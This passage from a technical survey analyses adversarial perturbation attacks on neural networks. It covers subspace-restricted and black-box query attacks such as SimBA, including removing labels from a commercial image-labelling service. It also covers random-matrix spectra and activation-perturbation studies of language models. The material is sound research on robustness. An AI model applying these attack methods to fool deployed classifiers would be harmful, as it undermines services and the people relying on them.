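| 100 | 5.5 (4.9 to 6.4) | 38.8 (34 to 45) |
| 1,000 | 1.75 (1.69 to 1.82) | 12.3 (11.8 to 12.8) |

Because of the square root, a small subspace is enough for a fairly strong attack. An attacker limited to 1% of the dimensions needs a perturbation only 10 times as long as the worst-case one, whatever d is.

### Semi-random noise

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) introduced this setting in *Robustness of classifiers*. They called it semi-random noise because the subspace is random but the perturbation within it is the worst possible. They proved the √(d/k) law for linear classifiers with any number of classes. With many classes, a random subspace might line up well with the boundary of some class that is normally out of reach, so the proof bounds the probability of an unusual projection for each class and adds these probabilities. With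 1,000 classes, d = 150,528 and k = 1,665, their formulas give a required length between 8.8r and 10.4r with a probability of about 98%.

They then extended the law to curved boundaries. At each point of the boundary between two classes, they consider the largest ball that touches the boundary there and lies entirely on one side. Let ρ be the smallest radius of any such ball, on either side and at any point. The law survives, with the required length between 0.875 and 1.45 times the flat value apart from the randomness of the projection, provided that

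ρ ≥ 5rd/k,

times a factor that approaches 1 as k grows. For k = 100 and d = 3,072, this means a radius of at least 154r. For k = 1,665 on ImageNet it is 452r, and for a single random direction on ImageNet it is more than 750,000r.

The ratio d/k appears because the attacker moves mostly parallel to the boundary. A perturbation of length r√(d/k) in such a direction changes the distance to a curved boundary by about r²d/(2kρ), which is small compared with r only if ρ is much larger than rd/(2k). An attacker confined to a smaller subspace has to travel further, so the boundary has to be flat over a larger region.

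The condition applies separately to the boundary between each pair of classes. The theorem therefore allows a class region to have sharp corners where two such boundaries meet, which can happen even with a linear classifier. It also excludes classes whose boundaries are too far away to matter.

To test the law, Fawzi and colleagues took 1,000 images per network, drew a new random subspace for each image, and searched it for the shortest successful perturbation with a method similar to DeepFool. LeNet is a small convolutional network, and VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger ones. The table shows the average length of these perturbations as a multiple of the shortest perturbation found without the restriction.

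| Share of dimensions, k/d | √(d/k) | LeNet, MNIST | LeNet, CIFAR-10 | VGG-F, ImageNet | VGG-19, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 2 | 2.00 | 2.02 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/16 | 4 | 4.04 | 4.08 | 4.08 | 4.08 |
| 1/36 | 6 | 6.18 | 6.24 | 6.18 | 6.12 |
| 1/64 | 8 | 8.08 | 8.48 | 8.24 | 8.24 |
| 1/100 | 10 | 10.5 | 11.0 | 10.4 | 10.4 |

The agreement is close for trained networks. It is also relevant to the experiments of Sutton and colleagues, in which random perturbations succeeded far more often than a flat boundary allows. One explanation was that the boundary curves towards the image with a radius of about 134r. If LeNet's boundaries on CIFAR-10 had this shape, an attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions would need a perturbation of only about 7.8r, but the measured average was 11.0r. This favours the other explanation, that the gradient attack used by Sutton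 and colleagues overestimated r, although they tested different networks.

Direct evidence on curvature is weaker. Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries, which looked almost straight except where two boundaries met. For one of the three classifiers, the curvature in these slices was low enough for the theorem to apply with k as small as d/1,000. But a slice shows the curvature in only one plane, and the theorem requires a bound that holds everywhere.

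They also hid a message in a photograph. The subspace consisted of combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at random positions and sizes, with d/k about 228. The best perturbation in this subspace was invisible, and it made the network classify the photograph as a pineapple. The theorem does not strictly cover this case, because a subspace of words is not uniformly random. For a random subspace of that size, the factor √(d/k) would be about 15.

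### Viable subspaces

According to Dohmatob and colleagues, Chuan Guo's 2020 doctoral thesis at Cornell University studied the same attacker's fooling rate, assuming Gaussian inputs and decision regions that are half-spaces or balls. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert then generalised these results to other distributions, classifiers and subspaces.

In their linear example, the inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, the decision boundary is a flat surface through the origin, and the subspace dimension k is about √d. With perturbations of length up to √(d/k), the attacker can fool the classifier on about 68% of inputs. For d = 3,072, the subspace has 55 dimensions and the perturbation limit is 7.5, compared with a typical input length of 55. An unrestricted attacker reaches the same fooling rate with a limit of 1.

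In a nonlinear classifier, the gradient changes direction from one input to the next, so a subspace may suit some inputs better than others. A subspace V is viable with share α and exception rate ν if

‖Π_V v(x)‖ ≥ α for at least a proportion 1 − ν of the inputs x,

where v(x) is the unit vector along the gradient at x. If V is itself random, the proportion is an average over draws of V as well. A uniformly random subspace is viable with α = √(k/d) − t and ν = 2 exp(−t²d/2), for any t between 0 and √(k/d). With k = 1,665, d = 150,528 and t = 0.01, the subspace contains at least 9.5% of the gradient's length for all but about 0.1% of inputs.

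The attacker can therefore draw one subspace in advance and use it for nearly every image, though the best perturbation within it will vary by image. The definition also covers non-random subspaces, such as those computed from a network's gradients, which can have a much larger α for the same k.

### Smooth and nearly flat boundaries

Viability describes the gradient at the input itself. To guarantee a successful attack, we also need to know how far the linear approximation holds. Write r_lin = f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖ for the linear estimate of the distance to the boundary, and suppose that the gradient changes by at most H per unit of distance. Let p = ‖Π_V ∇f(x)‖ be the slope in the steepest direction within V. After moving a distance s downhill in that direction, the attacker has lowered the output to at most

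f(x) − ps + Hs²/2.

This expression reaches zero only if f(x) ≤ p²/(2H). When it does, it first reaches zero at a distance of at most 2f(x)/p, which is at most twice what a flat boundary would require. Suppose also that the gradient has length at least β for all but a proportion γ of the inputs, and that ε is at most αβ/H. Then the average fooling rate is at least

P(r_lin ≤ αε/2) − ν − γ,

where the probability is over the inputs that the attacker is trying to move across the boundary.

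For example, let f(x) = 2 and let the gradient have length 4, so that r_lin = 0.5. With k = 100 and d = 3,072, the slope within the subspace is 0.72, and a flat boundary would be 2.8 away. If H = 0.1, the theorem's proof guarantees a crossing within 3.7. If H = 0.15, it guarantees nothing, because the slope could fall to zero before the output does. Without the restriction to a subspace, a crossing would be guaranteed for any H up to 4. The restriction reduces the largest H with a guarantee by a factor of d/k, as in the theorem on semi-random noise.

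A second theorem assumes that the gradient changes by at most θ within a distance R of the input, however abruptly. This suits networks built from ReLU units, which compute max(0, x) and whose gradients change in jumps. The output after a step of length s is then at most f(x) − (p − θ)s. For budgets up to R, the fooling rate is at least

P(r_lin ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − ν − γ,

provided that α is greater than θ/β. A gradient that changes by 10% of its length would barely affect an unrestricted attacker. But with α = 0.18, the guaranteed length rises from 5.5r_lin to 12.4r_lin, and with α = 0.105 it rises from 9.5r_lin to about 190r_lin.

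The 2022 preprint by Dohmatob and colleagues wrongly gives the constant as 1 − θ/(αβ). For a linear classifier θ is 0, so this constant would be 1 for every viable subspace, and restricting the attacker to the subspace would not make the attack any harder. That contradicts the preprint's own upper bound for half-spaces. Multiplying by the missing factor α gives α − θ/β, the correct constant, which appears in the proceedings version.

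That upper bound applies whenever f is convex, meaning that its graph lies on or above each of its tangent planes. A step of length s within V then cannot lower the output below f(x) − ps, so the attacker needs a step of length at least r_lin/‖Π_V v(x)‖. If ‖Π_V v(x)‖ is at most α̃ for every input, the fooling rate is at most P(r_lin ≤ α̃ε). For a linear classifier, the upper and lower bounds are equal.

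For other convex functions, the stated bound can be useless because its condition must hold at every input. If the boundary is a sphere, for instance, the gradient at some inputs lies entirely within V, so α̃ is 1. Applying the argument to each input separately avoids this and gives a fooling rate of at most P(r_lin ≤ ε‖Π_V v(X)‖).

### Where the attack fails

Even a large subspace can be useless to an attacker if it is orthogonal to the gradient. Suppose the class is the sign of the first coordinate and the attacker can change only the other 3,071 of 3,072 coordinates. The attacker then cannot change the class of any input. Dohmatob and colleagues note that the attack also fails for any convex f at an input where the gradient is orthogonal to the subspace. A uniformly random subspace has probability zero of being exactly orthogonal to a given gradient, but a subspace fixed by circumstances,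 such as the pixels in one corner of an image, may be nearly orthogonal to it.

A boundary that bends away from the input can also stop an attack confined to a random subspace V. Suppose the region the attacker wants to reach is a ball of radius 1 centred at the origin, and the input lies just outside it. An unrestricted attacker moves straight towards the centre. An attacker confined to V cannot change the part of the input orthogonal to V, which makes up nearly all of its length. If that part is longer than 1, no perturbation in V reaches the ball, however large.

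For k = 100 and d = 3,072, this happens for typical subspaces as soon as the input is more than 1.7% of the radius away from the ball. At a distance of 1% of the radius, the attack still works but needs 6.8r instead of 5.5r. In general, the attack is possible only if the radius is at least about 2rd/k. The condition of Fawzi and colleagues has a 5 in place of the 2, so it is not much stricter than necessary. In the earlier example of a ball-shaped class region, the same curvature helped the attacker, who started inside the ball.

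Dohmatob and colleagues compared their bounds with measured fooling rates. The simulated inputs were Gaussian vectors with d = 784, and a single coordinate determined the label. On these data, they attacked two-layer networks with 100 hidden units, some with purely random weights and others with only the output layer trained. For MNIST, they fully trained LeNet to tell the digit 0 from the digit 8. They ran PGD within random subspaces, varying the subspace dimension, and repeated each experiment five times.

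The measured fooling rates were above the predicted lower bounds in every case, by a visible gap that the paper attributes to using only first-order information about the network. However, the predictions used θ = 0 and an unlimited R, which would be true only of an exactly linear function. The experiments therefore show that the linear formula works as a cautious estimate for these networks, but they do not verify the theorem's assumptions.

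### Budgets measured in other norms

The √(d/k) law is specific to the l2 norm. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues measured how the success of PGD depends on k and ε under several norms. They attacked a small convolutional network on MNIST and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each image, they usually chose k input coordinates at random and let the attack change only those.

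The lp norm of a vector is the p-th root of the sum of the p-th powers of its coordinates' sizes. For p > 1, success turned out to depend on k and ε almost entirely through the single quantity

ε(k/d)^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The factor is √(k/d) for the l2 norm, where q is 2, and k/d for the l∞ norm, where q is 1. An attacker who controls 1% of the coordinates therefore needs 10 times the budget under the l2 norm and 100 times under the l∞ norm. At a fixed budget, attack success dropped markedly only when k/d fell below about 10%.

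A linear classifier shows where the exponent comes from. A perturbation with lp norm ε can change the output by at most ε times the lq norm of the gradient over the coordinates the attacker controls. The q-th power of that norm is a sum over coordinates, and a random k of the d coordinates contain on average a fraction k/d of the full sum. Taking the q-th root gives the factor (k/d)^(1/q). Under the l∞ norm, for example, each coordinate can move by the full ε, so the effect is proportional to the number of coordinates.

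The last step replaces the average of a root with the root of an average, which works well if many coordinates contribute to the gradient. If the entire gradient were in one pixel, a random 1% of the pixels would contain all of it 1% of the time and none of it otherwise. A uniformly random subspace avoids this problem because the length of the gradient's projection onto it concentrates around its average for every gradient.

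The formula breaks down at p = 1, where q is infinite and the factor becomes 1 for every k. The best l1 attack puts its whole budget into the coordinate with the largest derivative, so the budget needed depends on how the largest derivative among k coordinates compares with the largest among all d. Godfrey and colleagues estimate this ratio in their appendix by assuming Gaussian derivatives. For k = 100 and d = 3,072, the two maxima are about 2.6 and 3.6 standard deviations, so the attacker needs about 1.4 times the budget. On MNIST, the correction worked reasonably well for the smallest subspaces but overcorrected for those of intermediate size. On the larger networks, the attack's success rate sometimes fell as the budget grew, which suggests that PGD itself was failing.

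Godfrey and colleagues also compare their results with the bounds of Shafahi and colleagues. As they read those bounds, success under the l2 and l∞ norms should depend only on ε, not on k. They don't claim that their results contradict the bounds, because the bounds are meant to show that adversarial examples exist, not to estimate how success varies with k. Still, the measurements follow the linear model closely, which supports Goodfellow and colleagues' 2014 explanation.

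### Why black-box attacks need few queries

In a black-box attack, the attacker can query a classifier with chosen inputs and see its outputs, but not its weights or gradients. Queries take time and often cost money. An attacker who can use a perturbation ten times as long as the shortest adversarial one needs only a rough estimate of the gradient. This takes fewer queries than estimating every coordinate, which would require about 150,000 on ImageNet.

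Suppose the attacker draws m independent Gaussian vectors u₁, …, u_m and measures how much the output changes after a tiny step along each one. Each measurement gives approximately the inner product a_i = ∇f(x)·u_i. The sum of the vectors a_i u_i is a natural estimate of the gradient. To find the angle between this estimate and the true gradient, we can scale the gradient to length 1, which makes each a_i a standard Gaussian variable.

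The component of the estimate along the gradient is the sum of the a_i², which is about m. In each of the other d − 1 directions, the estimate is a sum of m random terms with variance about m in total. The length of this unwanted part is therefore about √(md). The cosine of the angle is

m/√(m² + md) = √(m/(m + d)).

When m is much smaller than d, this cosine is almost exactly √(m/d), the share of the gradient's length that lies in a random m-dimensional subspace, because the attacker has in effect explored such a subspace. For ImageNet, 1,665 measurements give a cosine of 0.105, so a perturbation of length 9.6r reaches a flat boundary. If the attacker uses perpendicular directions, the estimate is the exact projection of the gradient onto the subspace, and the length is 9.5r.

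Measuring the output is far more efficient than guessing. On ImageNet, an attacker making 2,000 random guesses needs a perturbation of length 114r for an even chance of crossing a flat boundary. An attacker who uses 2,000 queries to estimate the gradient needs only 8.7r, because each query measures how steep the function is in one more direction, whereas a failed guess provides almost no information.

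### SimBA

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019), in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, turned this idea into an attack called SimBA, which takes fewer than 20 lines of code. SimBA uses a set of perpendicular unit vectors, such as one for each colour value of each pixel. It picks a vector at random, adds 0.2 times that vector to the image and keeps the change if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise it tries subtracting the same amount, and if that does not help either, it moves on to another vector. It never uses the same vector twice, so by Pythagoras' theorem, T accepted steps produce a perturbation of length 0.2√T.

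A flat boundary allows us to estimate how many steps this takes. One of the two signs always helps, and a step of size h in a random direction brings the image closer to the boundary by about 0.8h/√d on average. The number of steps is therefore about

T = 1.25r√d/h,

which grows like √d, not d. Since the first sign is right half of the time, each step takes 1.5 queries on average. Guo and colleagues report 1.4 to 1.5.

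DeepFool's results for GoogLeNet suggest an r of about 0.4 on ImageNet, assuming pixel values from 0 to 1. With h = 0.2, the formula gives about 970 steps, 1,460 queries and a perturbation length of 6.2. In tests on 1,000 images with ResNet-50, SimBA needed 1,665 queries on average and produced perturbations with an average length of 3.98. The number of queries is close to the estimate, though the value of r comes from a different network. The perturbations were shorter than estimated, perhaps partly because a few difficult images raise the average number of queries more than the average length.

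SimBA uses 1,665 queries, which Dohmatob and colleagues mistakenly describe as the number of random coordinates it perturbs. At 1.4 to 1.5 queries per step, 1,665 queries correspond to roughly 1,150 directions. The best perturbation in a random subspace of that dimension would have length 11.4r. SimBA's would be about 25% longer, because it takes equal steps in all directions instead of larger steps where the slope is steeper.

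Guo and colleagues compared SimBA with earlier attacks on ImageNet, taking some of the results from other papers. The boundary attack uses only the predicted class, while Bandits-TD and SimBA use the scores.

| Attack | Average queries | Average l2 length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary attack | 123,407 | 5.98 | 100% |
| Boundary attack, low frequencies | 30,000 | 6.34 | 100% |
| Bandits-TD | 5,251 | 5.00 | 80.5% |
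| SimBA, single pixels | 1,665 | 3.98 | 98.6% |
| SimBA, low frequencies | 1,283 | 3.06 | 97.8% |

"Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks" also tests SimBA on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that labels images. The goal was to remove the top three labels from each of 50 images. SimBA succeeded on about 70% of them within 5,000 queries per image, which cost $7.50 at the time.

In the flat model, halving the step size doubles the number of queries but makes the perturbation less visible by shortening it by a factor of √2. The flat model is not exact. When Guo and colleagues tried random single-pixel changes on an ImageNet image, only 73% of them lowered the probability of the correct class with at least one sign. For smooth, low-frequency patterns, the figure was 98%.

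### Low-frequency subspaces

Those smooth patterns come from the discrete cosine transform, which writes an image as a sum of waves and is also the basis of JPEG compression. The lowest-frequency waves span a subspace that the attacker can choose without knowing anything about the network. Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) argued in *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* that this subspace should contain an unusually large share of the gradient, because most of the recognisable content of photographs is in the low frequencies and networks learn to respond to that content.

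They tested this with a gradient-based attack, run once in all 150,528 dimensions and once in each of three low-frequency subspaces. The table converts their mean squared errors into lengths, relative to the full-dimensional attack.

| Dimension k | Relative length, low frequencies | Relative length, random subspace (√(d/k)) | Success rate, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,352 | 1.6 | 8 | 100% |
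| 588 | 2.4 | 16 | 95.5% |
| 147 | 2.4 | 32 | 56.0% |

With 1/64 of the dimensions, the attack needs a perturbation only 1.6 times as long as the unrestricted one, rather than the 8 times expected for a random subspace. If the boundary were flat, this would mean that the subspace contains about 63% of the gradient's length, compared with 12.5% for a random subspace of the same size. The figures for the smallest subspace make the attack look more effective than it is, because it fails on nearly half of the images there. A subspace can be viable with a large α even if the attack fails on many images.

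Random noise also works better when confined to low frequencies. In the flat model, noise in a random subspace is no more effective than noise in all dimensions, because the benefit of fewer dimensions is cancelled by the loss of part of the gradient. In a low-frequency subspace with 63% of the gradient and k = 2,352, noise of a given length would move the output about five times as far as noise in all dimensions. Guo and colleagues found that random noise was much more successful at low frequencies, with the best results at about this dimension. Restricting the boundary attack to low frequencies cut its median number of queries by a factor of four, to about 1,000.

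The lower dimension alone does not explain the gain. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, compared subspaces of low, middle, high and randomly chosen frequencies. Low frequencies always worked best, except on CIFAR-10, where the advantage disappeared. They explain that such small images lack the range of frequencies found in larger photographs. Low frequencies also gave SimBA no advantage on CIFAR-10 in attacks that aimed for a randomly chosen class, where it needed 353 queries with low frequencies and 322 with single pixels.

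An attack restricted to low frequencies can also fail where one with a larger set of directions succeeds. In targeted attacks on ImageNet, the low-frequency version of SimBA had a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for the single-pixel version. But it still had not succeeded on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries, while the single-pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them.

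## When a random direction is nearly as strong as the worst one

A random perturbation has little effect on a single score. But an attacker may instead want to move a whole hidden layer as far as possible, and many perturbations may move it about equally far. How close a random one comes to the worst case depends on the singular values of the layer's Jacobian J.

### The stable rank

Let J have m rows and d columns, and let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be its singular values. If u₁, …, u_d are the coordinates of a random unit vector u along the right singular vectors, then

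‖Ju‖² = s₁²u₁² + s₂²u₂² + …

Each u_i² averages 1/d. The average of ‖Ju‖² is therefore ‖J‖_F²/d, where the Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. A random direction moves the outputs by about ‖J‖_F/√d, while the worst direction moves them by the operator norm ‖J‖. The ratio of the two is

√(stable rank/d),

where the stable rank is ‖J‖_F²/‖J‖². It lies between 1 and the smaller of m and d. *MSign* (2026), which deals with unstable training in language models, rearranges the definition as ‖J‖ = ‖J‖_F/√(stable rank). So for a given Frobenius norm, a lower stable rank makes the worst direction stronger and leaves the typical effect of a random one unchanged.

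| Jacobian with d = 3,072 | Stable rank | Random direction, relative to the worst |
|---|---|---|
| One score | 1 | 1.8% |
| Ten class scores | At most 10 | At most 5.7% |
| 300 equal singular values, the rest zero | 300 | 31% |
| All singular values equal | 3,072 | 100% |

The second row holds for every ten-class classifier on CIFAR-10, regardless of training, because a matrix with ten rows has at most ten nonzero singular values. The third row has the same form as the √(k/d) law for random subspaces because both ratios are the length of a unit vector's projection onto a much lower-dimensional subspace.

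Concentration of measure makes these figures reliable for individual directions. The length ‖Ju‖ has Lipschitz constant ‖J‖ as a function of u, so for random u on the unit sphere it varies by at most about ‖J‖/√d, which is 1/√(stable rank) of its typical size. With a stable rank of 100, ‖Ju‖ differs by about 10% or less between random directions, so an attacker gains little by trying several.

### Singular values of a Gaussian matrix

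A matrix A with m × d independent standard Gaussian entries is a simple model of a layer with random weights. If the attacker picks a unit vector u without looking at A, each of the m outputs is a standard Gaussian variable, and ‖Au‖ is close to √m. For the extreme singular values, *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) gives a theorem of Yehoram Gordon's. If m is at least d, then

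√m − √d ≤ E s_min ≤ E s_max ≤ √m + √d.

The largest singular value is the maximum of v·Au over all unit vectors u in d dimensions and v in m dimensions. The proof compares these Gaussian variables, one for each pair (u, v), with the simpler family g·u + h·v, where g and h are independent standard Gaussian vectors. For two pairs (u, v) and (u′, v′), let a = u·u′ and b = v·v′. The mean squared difference between the two variables is 2 − 2ab in the first family and 4 − 2a − 2b in the second. The second exceeds the first by 2(1 − a)(1 − b), which is never negative. By Slepian's comparison inequality, the family with the larger differences has the larger expected maximum. The maximum of g·u + h·v is ‖g‖ + ‖h‖, whose mean is at most √d + √m, so the expected largest singular value is also at most √d + √m.

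The smallest singular value is a minimum over u of a maximum over v, and Gordon extended the comparison to such cases. His version requires the differences in the two families to match whenever u = u′, which they do because a is then 1. It also requires the two families to have equal variances, so we add one independent Gaussian variable to every member of the first. The family with the larger differences then has the smaller expected minimum. For g·u + h·v, the minimum is ‖h‖ − ‖g‖. Its mean is at least √m − √d because the mean length of a Gaussian vector falls short of the square root of its dimension by an amount that shrinks as the dimension grows.

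These bounds are for averages, and the Gaussian concentration inequality extends them to individual matrices. Each singular value changes by at most the Frobenius norm of the change in A, so it has Lipschitz constant 1 as a function of the md entries. Therefore, all singular values lie between √m − √d − t and √m + √d + t with probability at least 1 − 2 exp(−t²/2), which is 97.8% for t = 3.

With m = 10,000 and d = 100, the singular values lie between 90 and 110, give or take 3. A random direction changes the outputs by about 100, which is 91% of the worst case, and no direction has an effect much below 82% of the worst case. In general, the effect of a random direction is 1/(1 + √(d/m)) times the worst case.

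| Outputs per input, m/d | Random direction, relative to the worst | Weakest direction, relative to the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 91% | 82% |
| 10 | 76% | 52% |
| 1 | 50% | About 0 |
| 1/10 | 24% | 0 |
| 1/100 | 9% | 0 |

When m is smaller than d, some directions have no effect at all, and the random attacker wastes most of the perturbation on them.

For a low-dimensional adversary, the relevant number of inputs is k, the dimension of the subspace, because the attacker cannot use the rest of the matrix. The first row of the table applies to an attacker who controls 100 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image fed into a Gaussian layer with 10,000 units. This attacker gains little from knowing the weights, because a random direction in those 100 dimensions is stretched nearly as much as the best one. With all 3,072 coordinates, the largest stretch would be about 155, and the random direction reaches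 only 64% of that.

### Moving a layer and changing a score

Suppose a classifier turns the hidden layer into a decision using the score w·Aδ, where w is a unit vector independent of A. Again let m = 10,000 and d = 100. The score's gradient with respect to the input is Aᵀw, a Gaussian vector of length about 10. The table gives typical effects of three unit perturbations.

| Direction | Movement of the hidden layer | Change in the score |
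|---|---|---|
| Random | 100 | 1 |
| Moves the layer furthest | 110 | 1.1 |
| Changes the score most | 100 | 10 |

The random direction moves the layer almost as far as the best direction does, but it changes the score only a tenth as much as the most effective direction. Even the direction that moves the layer furthest barely does better on the score, because with 10,000 outputs the layer can move a long way at right angles to w. The perturbation that changes the score most moves the layer no further than a random one does. A large movement in the hidden layer is therefore poor evidence that an attack will succeed, at least if w has no special relationship to the layer's strongest directions.

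In *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for random ReLU networks with one output. They scale the weights so that each hidden layer preserves squared length on average. Yet the Lipschitz constant of a network with a single hidden layer is of order √d with high probability, almost regardless of the layer's width. For deep networks, their lower bound is √d/4 and requires very wide layers, while their upper bound also grows exponentially with depth. They therefore leave open exactly how depth affects the Lipschitz constant.

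### How depth widens the gap

Bastounis and colleagues write the Jacobian of a deep network at a given input as a product in which each layer contributes its weight matrix and a diagonal matrix of its activation functions' slopes. We first consider a network without activation functions, made of L Gaussian d × d matrices whose entries have variance 1/d. Each matrix preserves the squared length of a fixed vector on average, so a random unit vector still has length about 1 after all L layers.

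The worst direction gains with every layer, but far less than the individual operator norms suggest. Each matrix has an operator norm of about 2, which gives an upper bound of 2^L for the product, or 1,024 for ten layers. If L stays fixed while d grows, the largest squared singular value of the product actually tends to

(L + 1)^(L+1)/L^L.

For ten layers this is 28.5, so the largest stretch is only 5.3. The strongest directions of successive matrices usually do not line up.

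*Generating random density matrices* (2010) gives this formula as the upper end of the Fuss–Catalan distribution, which describes the squared singular values of such products. Penson and Życzkowski (2011), in *Product of Ginibre matrices*, derived the distribution's exact density for every L. The formula follows from the distribution's moments. The average j-th power of the squared singular values tends to the binomial coefficient "(L + 1)j choose j" divided by Lj + 1. As j grows, the largest values dominate this average, so its j-th root approaches the upper end of the distribution. Applying Stirling's approximation for factorials to the binomial coefficient then gives the formula.

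| Layers L | Largest squared singular value | Random direction, relative to the worst |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | 6.75 | 38% |
| 5 | 14.9 | 26% |
| 10 | 28.5 | 19% |
| 100 | 273 | 6% |

The ratio falls roughly like 1/√L and does not depend on d. For a ten-layer product acting on CIFAR-10 images, a random perturbation moves the last layer's output 5.3 times less than the worst perturbation of the same size, and it changes a single score about 55 times less.

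ReLU units make the gap somewhat wider. In *Resurrecting the sigmoid in deep learning through dynamical isometry*, Pennington, Schoenholz and Ganguli (2017) show that the largest squared singular value grows like 2eL when the weights are Gaussian and scaled to keep the mean squared singular value at 1. This is twice as fast as without activation functions. At 100 layers, a random direction is about 4% as strong as the worst one. In a network of orthogonal matrices without activation functions, all singular values equal 1, so every direction is as strong as the worst. Deep ReLU networks cannot come close to this, even with orthogonal weights, but deep networks with sigmoid-shaped activation functions can.

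All of these results let the width grow first. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate*, Haas, Gatine and colleagues (2026) instead fix the width and let the depth grow, with random gates that switch units off as ReLU does. They prove that the leading singular values then separate exponentially. The stable rank falls towards 1, so a random direction ends up about 1/√d as strong as the worst one, as it is against a single score. But this takes many layers. For square Gaussian matrices without gates, their formula implies that the ratio of the first to the second singular value grows by a factor of e about every 2d layers, or 128 layers at width 64. Training can separate the leading singular values much sooner, as it did when a ten-layer network of width 64 with fixed gates learned a task of rank 10.

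### Singular values measured in language models

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keep a vector for each one. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (Fernando and Guitchounts, 2026) computed the Jacobian of each layer in three trained models at 1,000 text samples and multiplied the Jacobians together. The product describes how a small change to the vector at the first layer affects the vector at the last.

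They report an effective rank, calculated from the entropy of the squared singular values after scaling them to sum to 1. The effective rank is never smaller than the stable rank, so it gives an upper limit on how strong a random direction can be relative to the worst one.

| Model | Dimension d | Layers | Effective rank | Random direction, relative to the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 32 | 6.7 | At most about 4% |
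| OLMo 3 7B | 4,096 | 32 | About 42 | At most about 10% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 2,560 | 42 | 5.9 | At most about 5% |

In a product of 32 square Gaussian matrices, a random direction would be 11% as strong as the worst one. The gap is clearly wider for Llama and Gemma than depth alone produces in this simple model, and Llama's ratio is within a factor of three of 1/√d, the ratio for a single score.

Much of this gap comes from training. Before training, OLMo's effective rank was about 326, and the true value may be higher because the calculation kept only 512 singular values. The same limit makes the figure of 436 for Llama's last layer alone hard to interpret. To find the cause, Fernando and Guitchounts split each layer's sample-averaged Jacobian into a part that carries its eigenvalues and a remainder. Removing the remainder raised Llama's effective rank from 7.1 to 45. Replacing it with random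 numbers of the same total size raised the rank to 216, so the low rank depends on the remainder's structure as well as its size.

These Jacobians come from a context of one token, so they leave out the influence of earlier words. Averaging Jacobians can also hide a large gap between the worst direction and a random one. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) construct Jacobians that all have the same steeply falling singular values but stretch different directions most. Their average has nearly equal singular values, even though the gap exists at every input.

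Golden (2025), in *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings*, also found extremely low-dimensional structure in models from several families. Golden froze the nonlinear parts of each model at their values for one input to get matrices that reproduce the output for that input almost exactly. According to Fernando and Guitchounts, their stable rank fell to between 1 and 3 in Llama 3.2 3B. But perturbing the input would also change the frozen parts, so these matrices do not measure how sensitive the model is to an attack.

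### Random and learned directions in hidden layers

Perturbing hidden layers directly avoids some of these problems. But it requires access to the model's internal activations, so these experiments test how the network responds to a change in a vector and provide little evidence about what an attacker could achieve by typing text.

Ostrow and colleagues averaged Jacobians from the middle layer to the last over many contexts and later token positions in four language models. On new text, the average's 50 leading right singular vectors had larger and more consistent effects than 50 random directions. Consistency affects the ranking because an averaged Jacobian stretches a direction by the average size of the response times two factors between 0 and 1, which measure how well the responses agree across token positions and across contexts. A direction that changes the last layer's activations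 a lot, but differently each time, therefore ranks low.

The directions in which the activations vary most, which can be computed without derivatives, also moved the last layer much further than random directions did. In the largest model, Qwen3-14B, they matched the singular vectors after the first five.

Random directions may be weak partly because most of their length has no visible effect. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that 86% to 94% of a random perturbation falls in directions that the Jacobian maps to zero. If these percentages are of squared length, the part that can affect the output has 24% to 37% of the perturbation's length and also points in a random direction.

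Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested six models with larger perturbations, for which the Jacobian may no longer be accurate. They rotated the activation vector at an early layer towards a chosen direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how far the vector at the second-to-last layer moved. Small rotations had almost no effect. Beyond a certain angle the effect rose sharply, and this angle was smaller for directions with a meaning. One such direction was the average activations for sentences like "He ran home" minus those for sentences like "She ran home". The most responsive directions changed the model's predictions up to about 70 times as much as the least responsive.

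They also mixed pairs of directions to test whether a matrix can describe the response. If it can, the mixtures that produce a given response form an ellipse, whose equation has an exponent of 2. Random directions gave an average exponent of 2.03. The meaningful directions gave a median of 2.3, which means an equal mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 5% longer than either alone to have the same effect. If the same formula held for 4,096 equally sensitive, perpendicular directions, an equal mixture of them would have to be 1.7 times as long as any one alone. A random direction resembles such a mixture, so it may be somewhat weaker than the singular values predict.

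The difference between random and chosen directions is larger when researchers measure the model's behavior. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) tested whether models can report where in a text someone has altered their activations. Models located vectors that represented a concept far more often than random vectors of the same length. Over 180,000 trials per model, Qwen located random vectors 0.84% of the time, LLaMA 6.71% of the time, and Gemma never did.

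*Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) examines questions that a model answered correctly until they were reworded without changing the task. Two rewordings could both change the hidden-layer activations a lot, though only one changed the answer. A targeted change to the activations of one component in a Qwen model restored the correct answer in 13 of 27 failures, while 108 matched random changes restored none. In a second test, moving the activations toward those for the original wording repaired 16 of 37 failures. Directions taken from other questions with the same answer letter worked in 10 of 148 attempts, and random directions worked in none of 148.

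## Attacks computed from singular vectors of the network's Jacobian

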